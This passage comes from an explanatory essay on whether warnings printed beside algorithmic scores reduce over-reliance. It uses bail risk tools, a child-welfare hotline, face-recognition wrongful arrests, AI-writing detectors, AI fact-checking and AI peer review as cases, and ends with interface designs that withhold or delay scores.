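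Suppose money bail keeps half of defendants in jail, and jailing someone does 1 unit of harm to the judge's reputation while a visible mistake does 5. The judge then requires money bail whenever the risk of misconduct is above 0.5 × 1 / 5, or 10%. If she can share the blame with the legislature and the harm from a mistake falls to 2.5, her threshold rises to 20%. A defendant with a 15% risk now goes home without paying, although the judge's view of the risk has not changed.

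A caveat might instead lead a judge to follow the score less, even if she thinks it is accurate. If the file includes a warning that the score may be wrong, a judge who follows the score will find it harder to share the blame when a released defendant commits a crime. This follows from Albright's model, but Albright tested the effect of adding a recommendation, not a warning.

The Kentucky result also concerns how often judges followed the recommendation, not whether their decisions became more accurate. The low rate of release before the law partly reflected a disagreement about policy. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching the judges' existing practice would have recommended release without money bail only for scores below 4, whereas the legislature chose scores below 14. More lenient bail does not necessarily mean fewer people in jail. An analysis published by the American Constitution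 Society (2018) found that reforms built around risk scores had little or no effect on incarceration rates in Kentucky or Virginia.

A caveat can do little to reduce reliance on a score that judges already ignore. Some judges have practical reasons to ignore it. In a survey of Virginia judges described in *Judging Risk*, strong majorities agreed that the risk of reoffending should influence the sentences of eligible offenders and that their area lacked adequate alternatives to prison. A judge who has no treatment programme to send people to can do little with a low score, even if she trusts it. Other judges dismissed the tool, including one who paid the worksheets little attention and added, "I also don't go to psychics." *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that Pennsylvania judges overwhelmingly ignore a sentencing tool introduced in 2020, and argues that personal distrust can't explain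 this.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had better reasons to depart from their scores. They decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016, software has given most reports a score from 1 to 20, using county records to predict whether a child will be placed outside the home or become the subject of another report. If the placement score is 18 or higher, staff need a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

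For a time, the software miscalculated some scores because database queries wrongly returned zeros. A parent's record might show no earlier contact with the county when there had been some. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores staff should have seen. Most were the same as the displayed scores or close to them. Where they differed, staff were less likely to follow the displayed score, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

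No caveat could have described this fault before anyone discovered it. But staff had heard the caller and could look up the family's records themselves. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* suggests that this access to the correct information helped them make better decisions when the software's inputs were wrong. For example, a worker who could see three earlier investigations could take them into account without knowing that the software had counted none.

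But the result does not prove that staff recognised the wrong scores. A worker might never look at the score and always investigate families with several earlier reports. When the software missed those reports and displayed a low score, she would seem to have corrected it. De-Arteaga and colleagues show that screening decisions changed markedly after the software arrived, so staff as a group were not ignoring it, but some of the apparent corrections may have come from people who always gave it little weight.

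The "correct" score is also only what the software would have calculated from the right data. Staff who departed from a wrong score moved closer to the software's intended prediction, but they were not necessarily right about the child. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that staff were never supposed to follow the score in every case, because they also had to consider the caller's account, recent investigations and the county's resources.

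Reviewers may also correct errors in one direction more than the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human mistakes. The judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. A general caveat that makes reviewers more willing to depart from a score could strengthen this asymmetry.

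### Radiologists and the weight of their own reading

A radiologist sees much of the same evidence as the software, because both examine the image. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) studied how professional radiologists use AI predictions. According to Angelova and colleagues, the predictions in that study did not improve radiologists' accuracy on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this partly to radiologists giving the AI too little weight relative to their own reading.

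Giving a good prediction too little weight can waste it. Suppose, for example, that half the patients in a clinic have a certain disease. For one patient, the AI's evidence favours disease by four to one, and the radiologist's own reading favours health by two to one. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, she should multiply the odds to get 4 × 1/2 = 2, or a 67% chance of disease.

She can underweight the AI by raising its odds to a power below one. With half weight, the AI's odds of four to one become 4^0.5, or two to one, and she combines them with her own reading to get a 50% chance of disease. If a caveat then lowers the weight to a quarter, the AI's odds become about 1.4 to one and her estimate falls to 41%. She may now send the patient home, although the AI's prediction at full weight and her own reading together make disease twice as likely as not.

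Giving the AI's score full weight is correct only if it is independent of the radiologist's own reading. If both are based on the same shadow on the image, multiplying their odds counts the shadow twice, so she should give the score less weight. She may also have information about the patient that the AI lacks. A reviewer who discounts a score may therefore be right to do so, but she needs a better reason than a preference for her own judgement.

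Evidence from other professions is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation hired worse employees, and another study that found no measurable justification for most of doctors' departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat. But they also cite evidence that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more.

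### Telling sound discounting from costly discounting

None of these studies of professionals compared reviewers with and without a caveat, so we can only infer how a warning would affect these reviewers from how they already behave. In two of the settings, the rules encouraged reviewers to follow the score. Kentucky's law recommended leniency, and the hotline required a supervisor's approval to close high-scoring cases. The experiments with Wisconsin's warnings give more direct evidence, but their participants were lay people, not judges.

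An organisation can find out which kind of discounting its reviewers do by checking how often the scores they override turn out to be wrong. Suppose the insurer's label is right on 80 of 100 claims, and a handler overrides 20 labels and follows 80.

| Overridden labels that were wrong | Followed labels that were wrong | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 68 |
| 8 of 20 | 12 of 80 | 76 |
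| 12 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 84 |

In the first row, the labels she overrides are wrong as often as the ones she follows, so she might as well have chosen which to override at random. In the second, she has some ability to spot errors, because 40% of the labels she overrides are wrong, compared with 15% of the ones she follows. But she still does worse than the software, which would get 80 right. She beats it only in the third row, because more than half of the labels she overrides there are wrong.

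Organisations often learn the outcome of only one kind of decision. If an insurer refuses a claim, it may never discover that the customer was honest. A court sees how released defendants behave, but not how detained ones would have behaved. In Angelova's data, slightly more than half of the overrides detained someone whom the software had recommended releasing, so the court could not check whether those overrides were right.

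The remaining overrides are also easy to misread. Defendants whom judges released against the recommendation were almost 15 percentage points more likely to miss court or be rearrested than low-risk defendants released in line with it. This suggests that the scores contain useful information, but not that the judges chose badly, since they may have released the safest people in a high-risk group. To find out, we would need to know how the high-risk defendants who stayed in jail would have behaved if released, which nobody could observe.

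In Angelova and colleagues' study, the share of judges who did worse than the software could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether we assume that none or all of the detained defendants would have reoffended or missed court.

The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, which let the researchers narrow this range. Different judges saw similar defendants, and the most lenient released people whom others would have jailed. For each cut-off on the risk score, the researchers plotted every judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct among those the judge released. They then extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone below the cut-off, to estimate how the software's choices would have turned out.

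The estimate for all defendants was 14.7%, compared with 15.9% among those the judges had released. The estimate has a margin of error of about two points either way, so the difference may be due to chance, though taken literally it means that the people in jail were less risky on average than the people who went free. Even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise to identify which individual judges did better than the software, so a small claims office could not sort its handlers this way.

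Unlike a court, the insurer has the simpler option of investigating a random sample of all claims, including those its handlers refused, and comparing the results with both the labels and the decisions. This works only if the label records what the handler is trying to judge. At the hotline, a worker might rightly close a high-scoring case because another team had just investigated the family, but a comparison based only on later placements could count her decision as a mistake.

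A good record of past overrides does not show that a caveat would help, because the new overrides it prompts may be less accurate. Suppose the handler in the third row reads a caveat and overrides 26 labels instead of 20, and that 14 of those labels are wrong instead of 12. More than half of her overrides are still correct, but two of the six extra ones caught an error and four rejected a right label, so she gets 82 claims right instead of 84. To detect this, the insurer would have to show the caveat on a random half of claims and investigate samples from both halves.

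## Caveats in use: police face matches and AI-writing detectors

Police departments and universities have printed caveats beside automated results for years. Evidence of their effect comes mainly from lawsuits, newspaper investigations and complaints. These sources can't show how much a caveat changes the average decision, but they show how professionals responded to caveats when a wrong result could put someone in jail or delay a degree.

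### A lead and not an identification

Face recognition software turns a photograph of an unknown person, called the probe image, into a numerical code and compares it with the codes of photographs in a database, such as mug shots or driving licence photos. It typically lists possible matches, with the most similar first. The list can look just as convincing when the culprit's photograph is not in the database. If the database includes the culprit in half of all searches, and the software ranks him first in 80% of those searches, the first name on the list is right in only 40% of all searches.

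In March 2019, the Michigan State Police sent Detroit police a face-match report on Robert Williams. The *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union and a University of Michigan law clinic filed for him, reproduces the report's notice: "THIS DOCUMENT IS NOT A POSITIVE IDENTIFICATION. IT IS AN INVESTIGATIVE LEAD ONLY". The notice added that the match was not probable cause (the reasonable grounds American police need for an arrest) and that police had to investigate further. The words "investigative lead only" stood out in red.

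This caveat is general, but it is much blunter than Wisconsin's cautions for judges, and it told the reader what not to do with the result. The bluntness was justified. The ACLU complaint quotes Detroit's former police chief, James Craig, as estimating that the technology would misidentify people 96% of the time if police used it by itself. His estimate was a remark, not a measurement, but if most results are wrong, even an across-the-board cut in reliance meets the break-even condition.

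### How Detroit police came to arrest Robert Williams

The complaint's account of the investigation is an allegation, and Detroit settled without admitting liability. In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in the city. Security cameras filmed him from above, with a baseball cap shading his face. Five months later, a detective began the investigation by sending a blurred still from the footage for a face search.

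According to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), the state's software returned hundreds of possible matches, and a trained examiner picked Williams from them. She later testified that she had "loved" his facial hair pattern and the thickness of his lips. The report that reached Detroit left out the other candidates and the software's confidence score. The matching photo came from an expired driving licence. The state also had a newer licence photo of Williams, which the search had not returned as a likely match.

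Detective Donald Bussa took over the case in May 2019. He tried to show a photo lineup to people who had been in the shop, but the company did not want to make its employees appear in court, and the one employee he approached never took part. In July he showed six photographs, including Williams's newer licence photo, to a security consultant who had only watched the same footage. Another detective had told her that face recognition had already produced a match. She compared the photographs with a still from the footage while both detectives stood beside her, and chose Williams.

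Bussa requested an arrest warrant the same day. He wrote that face recognition "came back with a hit" and that the consultant had identified Williams. He did not mention that she had never seen the thief in person or that the probe image was poor. A supervisor from the timekeeping office, who had no investigative experience, signed the request. A prosecutor and a magistrate then approved it without seeing the footage.

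In January 2020 police arrested Williams on his driveway in front of his wife and daughters and kept him in jail for about 30 hours. When officers showed him the still, he held it up to his face, and they realised he was not the man in the picture. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks after the arrest.

In one sense Bussa did what the notice required, because he investigated further before asking for a warrant. But a face search finds people who look like the culprit, and a witness at a lineup picks the person who looks most like the culprit, so the lineup largely repeats the search. Suppose one lead in ten is right. Independent evidence, perhaps the location of a phone, that fits 90% of culprits and 5% of innocent people would raise the chance that police have the right man to 67%. A lineup identification would raise it only to 14% if a witness would pick 90% of culprits but also 60%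 of innocent lookalikes.

The notice did not explain this difference, so a reader who took it seriously could still think that a lineup satisfied it. Police could have made better checks. Williams had been driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft. Police also had a licence plate from other thefts they suspected the same man had committed, and the plate had no connection to Williams.

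### A caveat that stays behind

The report sent to the detective carried the notice, but the prosecutor and the magistrate were reviewers too, and the request they read described a hit. The same thing happened in another case, described in NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a brief partly on behalf of criminal defence lawyers. A detective was warned that a face match was only an investigative lead. He then applied for a search warrant without mentioning face recognition, and wrote that police had "received an identification" from the "Fusion center". The trial judge suppressed the evidence from the search, and prosecutors appealed, according to the ACLU of Ohio.

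Yu and Wessler, lawyers at the ACLU, describe a case in which the match passed through more people. Someone on an email list for police and private investigators ran a bank's security image through face recognition and sent back the name of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. The bank's investigator told police in one Maryland county that face recognition software had identified her, but told police in two other counties only that the suspect had been "recognized". Williams, who had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

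A caveat printed beside a score reaches later readers only if people pass on the page itself. When someone restates a face match in their own words, the next reader gets the name without the caveat. Participants in the experiments always saw the caveat and the score together, so the experiments would not have detected this problem.

### What Detroit changed

Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed to new rules. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) makes those rules enforceable for four years. Every match report must now carry a longer notice. It repeats that the result is not a positive identification, explains that accuracy depends on the quality, lighting and angle of the probe image, and warns that any result will be false if the suspect has no photo in the database.

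The repeated sentence is probably the least useful part. Detroit's procedures had included almost the same words since April 2019, before Bussa took over the case. Detroit police still arrested another innocent person, Porcha Woodruff, after a face match in February 2023. She was eight months pregnant, unlike the suspect in the photo.

The settlement also requires two case-level caveats. The examiner must list every feature of the probe image that could make the result less reliable, such as low light or a partly hidden face. The examiner must also disclose how many other photos of the same person the database contains. ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) explains that the search could have returned these photos but did not.

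Such a disclosure can be strong evidence. Suppose the software would match a second photo of the true culprit 70% of the time, but a second photo of an innocent lookalike only 20% of the time. If the second photo fails to match, the chance that a lead is right falls from, say, 40% to 20%. In Williams's case, the disclosure would have drawn attention to the newer licence photo.

Police must attach the report to any request for a warrant against the person it names, so that the caveat reaches the prosecutor and magistrate. The settlement also changed how police run lineups, required training on the technology's risks, and barred arrests based only on a match and a lineup. Because these changes were simultaneous, a fall in wrongful arrests in Detroit would not show how much the caveat contributed.

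### Departments that ignored their own policies

The Washington Post identified 75 police departments that use face recognition. Forty of them shared records of cases in which a match had led to an arrest, and 23 of those gave enough detail to show whether officers had corroborated the match. Fifteen of the 23, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases this contradicted the department's own policy.

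These figures count departments, not arrests, so a department with one uncorroborated arrest among a hundred sound ones would be among the fifteen. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because most departments do not have to report their use of the technology and few keep records of it.

Some officers' own words suggest they treated a lead as a fact. In one report, police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". In St. Louis, where the policy called such results "nonscientific" and ruled them out as the only basis for a decision, a detective built a case against Christopher Gatlin from a picture of a half-covered face. The only other evidence was a lineup shown to a victim with a brain injury, who first pointed to a different man. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail. His lawyer later asked the detective in court whether this was a reliable way to identify a suspect, and the detective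 said he did not think it was.

A caveat about the software, such as a warning about blurred images or false matches, would not have addressed every error. In Miami, the software correctly identified Jason Vernau as the man in a bank's security footage, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip. He had been cashing a legitimate cheque on the day of a fraud. The general instruction to investigate further would have helped him.

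A number on the report can also weaken the caveat. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) describes how police in Jacksonville Beach recorded a match with 93% confidence to Robert Dillon, who lived some 300 miles away. A rating of how alike two photographs are does not account for the chance that the real culprit is missing from the database, but an officer might read 93% as a 7% chance of error. Police arrested Dillon even after checking licence plate readers, which had not detected his vehicles in the town around the time of the crime.

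Courts have begun to decide the legal consequences when an officer disregards such a policy. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit against a detective in Florence, where department policy allegedly treats matches only as leads. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's view that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing, and the case has not gone to trial. The Post had already found four uncorroborated arrests in Florence. The local prosecutor said that officers must be free to use common sense.

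### Professionals who doubt the match and use it

Police and lawyers seem to be sceptical of algorithms. *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,019 Americans with experience in law enforcement or legal work, about 3% of whom had been judges. In one experiment, respondents imagined that they were judges and that police had asked them for a warrant to search a robbery suspect's home. The evidence came from an anonymous informant, an eyewitness or a face recognition program, and in each version the source's confidence was 75%.

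Overall, about 48% said they were likely to issue the warrant and 42% said they were unlikely to. Support was about five points higher with face recognition than with the informant, and almost the same as with the eyewitness. The paper's introduction says respondents relied on face recognition more than eyewitnesses, but its results do not show this. Some people who voiced doubts still said they would probably approve the search, including one who wrote that the data "can be biased on race".

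The same gap appeared when respondents predicted reoffending. One wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" and then changed their forecasts to match the algorithm's exactly. On average, respondents gave the algorithm about six percentage points more weight than they gave an experienced judge.

Kennedy and colleagues did not test a caveat, and approving a search on a 75% chance may be reasonable if the figure is accurate. But their results weaken the explanation that officers follow wrong matches because nobody has told them to be sceptical. A notice that only expresses doubt may repeat what its readers already think.

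### Base rates and the AI-writing detector

Universities have a similar problem with AI-writing detectors, software that estimates how much of an essay a language model wrote. One of the best known comes from Turnitin, whose software many universities already used to find copied text. The detector's score is the percentage of the text it attributes to a language model, but a tutor could easily mistake it for the probability that the student cheated. Turnitin warns that the score can be wrong about both human and machine writing and should not be the sole basis for action against a student.

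An example shows why the second part matters. Suppose students submit 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by a language model. The detector flags 85% of the machine-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| Who wrote the essay | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Language model (100) | 85 | 15 |
| Student (900) | 9 | 891 |

Suppose a language model wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, and a detector flags 85 of those and nine of the 900 that students wrote themselves. Almost 10% of the 94 flagged essays are then the students' own work, but a tutor who reads "1% false positives" may think that only 1% of the students she accuses are innocent. If a language model had written only 20 of the 1,000 essays, 37% of the flagged essays would be the students' own, because the same detector would flag far fewer AI-written essays and slightly more student-written ones. At the same false positive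 rate, a university where 10,000 honest students each submit eight essays a year would get about 800 false flags.

The tutor therefore needs other evidence, and as with the lineup, it has to be independent. If she rereads a flagged essay and finds it stiff and formulaic, she may be reacting to the same features as the detector. Drafts are more informative. Suppose that 80% of the wrongly flagged students can produce convincing drafts, but only 10% of those who used a language model can. Then about 2% of the flagged students without drafts are innocent, compared with almost half of those with drafts, so the tutor has no good basis for punishing any student who produces them.

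In 2024, Turnitin also went beyond a caveat and began showing an asterisk instead of a number for scores from 1% to 19%, because false positives are more common in that range. Suppose 16 of the 94 flagged essays in the example have low scores, and students wrote six of those 16 themselves. Hiding the low scores would remove six of the nine false flags and only ten of the 85 correct ones. About 4% of the remaining flags would be wrong.

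Replacing a score with an asterisk works even if the tutor never reads a caveat, and it leaves her no number to anchor on. Detroit's rule that examiners must reject unsuitable probe images works similarly for face matches. Withholding results also removes some correct ones. A suspicious tutor may still treat the asterisk as a hint, since it shows that the software found something. The remaining scores may also seem more reliable than they are, as the answers without a hedge may have in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment.

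### Misconduct cases at Australian Catholic University

In October 2025 the Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases of academic misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university had been using Turnitin's detector, which it abandoned in March 2025. Students who said they had done their own work described waiting months for a decision while the university withheld their results. Some had to hand over notes or their internet search history to defend themselves.

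Tania Broadley, the deputy vice-chancellor, replied that the figures were substantially overstated. She said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and that it immediately dismissed any case where the Turnitin report was the only evidence.

If so, the university obeyed the caveat when it reached its verdicts. But a tutor may not think of a referral as "action against a student", even though it can delay a degree for months. Police can make the same distinction. In all eight wrongful arrests that the Post counted, the case eventually collapsed for lack of evidence, but only after the person had been jailed. A caveat that takes effect only at the final decision does not protect people from the earlier steps.

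The dismissals are a poor measure of the detector's errors. Some referrals concerned other kinds of misconduct or rested on other evidence. A panel that lacks proof may dismiss a case against a student who cheated, and an honest student may accept a penalty to end the process.

### Why a list of errors cannot measure a caveat

Yu and Wessler list 14 people whom American police wrongly arrested after a face match, and point out that disclaimers and department policies did not prevent these arrests. The cases show that a prominent notice is not enough by itself, though notices may still have some effect.

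Newspaper reports of wrongful arrests can't show whether the notice changes what officers do, because they leave out the false matches that officers drop. When an officer reads the notice, checks where the suspect was and closes the file, there is nothing for a reporter or a lawyer to find. Suppose police receive 1,000 false matches and arrest ten innocent people. Newspapers would report the same ten stories whether the notice persuaded officers to drop the other 990 matches or nobody read it and alibis and other evidence cleared those suspects.

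One apparent exception came to light only because another department wrongly relied on a match. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, used a match from the company Clearview AI to obtain a warrant for Angela Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee and spent almost six months in custody. According to her lawsuit, as relayed in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nobody had corroborated it. We can't tell whether West Fargo's officers were responding to a disclaimer, to their department's policy against relying only on a match, or to their own experience.

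Detroit's settlement requires an audit of face searches since 2017 that led to an arrest or a warrant, to find out how many had independent evidence behind them. This is better than a list of scandals because it includes sound arrests. However, it omits the leads that detectives dropped, where the effect of a successful caveat would appear. The police log all requests, so they could count the dropped leads too. They would also need comparable cases without the caveat to know how many leads detectives would have dropped anyway.

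### Who takes the blame

A caveat also affects who is responsible for a mistake. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* argues that people often cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies then let vendors and agencies escape accountability for flawed software. On this view, a notice calling for further investigation mainly protects the organisation that printed it.

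The lawsuits give this criticism some support. Lipps is suing Fargo and its detective, and her complaint cites vendors' disclaimers as a sign that police should have known better (Biometric Update, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). Williams's lawyers made the same argument against Bussa, citing the notice on the match report. In a Reno, Nevada, case, an officer testified that he took full responsibility for a wrongful arrest because he had not corroborated the match, according to Biometric Update. When the Post asked about the examiner who had picked Williams, the Michigan State Police declined to discuss the error but said that it relied on investigators to corroborate its leads.

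Vendors respond that they sell leads, or information for a teacher's judgement, and that the customer makes the decision. Clearview AI describes its platform this way and puts a disclaimer on its search results. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* makes a similar argument, summarising the Post's findings as showing that police, not the software, arrest people.

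This is a fair answer where the reviewer has better evidence than the vendor. Clearview could not have known where Lipps was on the day of a theft, but a detective could have checked her bank records. The answer is less convincing for a tutor who has only the essay and a percentage. It also does not excuse a vendor or agency for leaving information out of a notice. Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project, quoted in the Post, says that nobody has independently tested the software's accuracy as police typically use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list. Without an accuracy figure from such a test, a notice has the same weakness as Wisconsin's cautions.

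A ruling that holds officers personally liable for ignoring a notice might give the notice more force. Kentucky judges released more defendants when a recommendation let them share the blame, so detectives who face personal liability could be slower to act on a match. But they could also leave the match out of their paperwork. Wessler says that some police already avoid recording their use of AI, and a prosecutor or magistrate who does not know about a match cannot ask about the caveat.

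## Changing what the reviewer sees instead of adding a warning

When a score comes with a caveat, the reviewer still sees the score and has to correct for it herself. An organisation can instead show her the evidence without the score, hold the score back until she has decided, or show it only in cases where it will probably help. These designs can work even if she never reads a warning, but they take time, and some of them hide correct scores.

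### Showing the evidence without the verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested what people should see when an AI helps them check facts. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, took 1,918 sentences from real answers by Google's chatbot Gemini. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority view as correct. They then trained an AI checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, explains how they bear on each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of usable runs that gave this verdict as the checker's confidence.

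The AI checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while online raters working alone were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of raters did better. Human reviewers are most useful on these sentences, so the researchers wanted to know which kind of AI help would suit them there. They showed nine groups of raters different parts of the checker's output and gave a tenth group no help.

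| What raters saw | Raters right when the AI was right | Raters right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus explanation, verdict and confidence | 84% | about 46% |

The 46% is converted from Jain and colleagues' regression coefficient, which differs clearly from no help (p < 0.001). A right verdict raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by about 15. Because the AI was wrong on two in five of these sentences, the full output raised overall accuracy only from 67.3% to about 69%. Raters who saw the evidence without a verdict reached 73.3%.

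Compared with showing the evidence alone, showing the full output gained about 5 points when the AI was right and lost about 18 when it was wrong. If those effects held elsewhere, the full output would be better when the AI was right more than about 79% of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some fuller displays worked better than the evidence alone on sentences where the AI was more confident.

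The harm from wrong verdicts is better established than the benefit of evidence. The benefit had a p-value of 0.023, but it was one of nine comparisons with the group that had no help. When the researchers paid a bonus for accuracy, raters with the evidence scored 72.4% and raters without help scored 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. In a later round, when many raters had more practice, the evidence made no detectable difference. Wrong verdicts misled raters with or without the confidence figure, even when raters were offered a bonus equal to their hourly pay. In the later round, the full output lowered accuracy on sentences with wrong verdicts from 74.1% to 70.0%.

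All the raters with AI help had read warnings. The introduction said that the assistant could make mistakes, a notice in the box said that its information could be misleading, and each verdict carried the words "could be incorrect". There was still plenty of over-reliance. The experiment can't show whether the warnings reduced it, because no group saw the verdict without them.

The confidence figure is closer to a test of a caveat attached to individual cases. On these sentences it showed "low", followed by a percentage. Marking verdicts as doubtful in this way helped little, if at all: among raters who saw the evidence, explanation and verdict, those who also saw the figure were right on about 46% of the sentences that the AI got wrong, compared with about 43% for those who didn't.

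The same confidence figure helped more when the researchers used it to decide which sentences people would rate than when they showed it to raters. They accepted the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62% and sent only the other sentences to people. This raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when people also had the evidence. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so accuracy might be a little lower on new ones.

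Every form of help also made raters slower, and search results alone slowed them most. The design suits facts that somebody can look up. For example, an insurer could replace "fraud risk: high" with "the bag tag number does not match the airline's report", which the handler can check with a phone call. A court could not use the design for a prediction of what a defendant will do next year, because there is no source to quote to the judge.

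### AI reviews at scientific conferences

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at AAAI-26, a major artificial intelligence conference. Each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review received one review clearly labelled as AI-generated, alongside at least two human ones. The AI review contained no rating and no recommendation to accept or reject. Senior committee members could read it before choosing which papers to advance.

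When an AI review omits the rating, reviewers have no number to anchor on, although a long list of weaknesses can still suggest a verdict. The pilot can't show whether omitting the rating mattered, because none of its AI reviews included a rating and every fully reviewed paper had an AI review.

Biswas and colleagues measured people's reactions with a voluntary survey. Of those who answered about the AI reviews, 53.9% found them useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not.

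The 13.8% is weak evidence that the reviews had little influence, because it relies on people's own accounts of what swayed them. If that rate held for two human reviewers on every paper, the AI would still have changed more than 6,000 evaluations, and nobody knows how many of those changes were improvements. The researchers' system found 64% of the 783 errors they planted in published papers, so a committee member who treated its review as a complete check could miss many errors.

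At another AI conference, ICLR 2025, reviewers saw the AI's comments only after submitting their own reviews and scores. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025) randomly selected about half of some 45,000 reviews for feedback. About an hour after submission, reviewers received private suggestions, which the conference identified as AI-generated. Most were requests to make a vague criticism more specific, for example by naming the experiment the reviewer thought was missing.

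Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The group selected for feedback also included reviews that needed none, but if all of those are counted as unrevised, the figure is still 22%. Neither average scores nor the share of papers accepted (32.3% with feedback and 30.8% without) changed significantly.

These results show that many reviewers will reopen a finished review when something specific prompts them, but not that reviewers who have recorded a first decision can resist bad advice. The suggestions were about how clearly reviewers had explained themselves and seldom about whether they were right about the paper, so reviewers had little reason to change their scores.

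In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 of the ICLR reviewers. Of these, 78.4% had considered revising their reviews and 56.9% said they had done so. More experienced reviewers were less likely to make changes. Some called the suggestions redundant or too focused on wording, and one said he hadn't acted on them because he was lazy. On average, reviewers did not feel less accountable for their reviews.

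The 56.9% is more than twice the rate that Thakkar and colleagues recorded, probably because people who had engaged with the feedback were more willing to answer questions about it. The AAAI-26 survey may have the same bias.

Everyone who saw the AI's text at the two conferences knew where it came from, but neither conference tested an added warning about its errors. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) also found no experiment on a related kind of notice, testing whether a statement that a paper's authors used AI changes, by itself, how a human reviewer rates the paper.

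### Deciding before the score appears

The ICLR trial used a simple version of decide-first advice. At the insurer, the claims handler would read the file and record "pay" or "refuse" before seeing the fraud label, so the label couldn't anchor that first decision. She could then keep her decision or change it.

The design also shows her which claims to recheck. Suppose she is right on 70 of 100 claims on her own, the label is right on 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree on 62 claims, 56 of them correctly. Of the 38 disagreements, the label is right in 24 and she is right in 14. If she investigates only the disagreements and settles four in five of them correctly, she gets about 86 claims right, more than she or the software would alone. The six claims that both get wrong still go through without a second look.

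The reviewer may instead defend her first answer. If she keeps it in three quarters of the disagreements without investigating, she gets about 73 claims right, fewer than if she had accepted every label. This is a risk because people who take advice usually stay too close to their own first estimate. A first decision also didn't make warnings work in Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment, where Wisconsin's cautions left bail decisions unchanged whether or not participants had made a first decision.

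Requiring handlers to decide before they see the label adds time to every case. They have to fully judge each claim, including the many on which the label would have been right, whereas handlers who see the label first can settle obvious claims at a glance.

### Requesting the score or waiting for it

An interface can also delay the score or hide it until the reviewer clicks, which gives her a chance to look at the case first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call such designs cognitive forcing functions, a term that also covers having the reviewer decide before she sees the score. In their experiment, cognitive forcing significantly reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing people the AI's recommendation and an explanation.

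Buçinca and colleagues found that people tended to trust and like a system less when it helped them perform better. An organisation that chose its software by a satisfaction survey could therefore pick the design that produces more mistakes. The benefit also went disproportionately to people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking. Reviewers who copy labels to avoid effort may gain the least.

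A request button helps only if the reviewer knows when she needs the score. Suppose the handler, who again gets 70 of 100 claims right by herself, requests the label on 40 claims and follows it. The label is right 80% of the time, even on hard claims. If the 40 are hard claims that she would get right only half the time, she gets 82 of the 100 right. If her requests are unrelated to difficulty, she gets 74 right. She would get 80 right by accepting every label. The overconfident participants in the lie-detection experiment would probably not have pressed the button on many transcripts where they needed the score.

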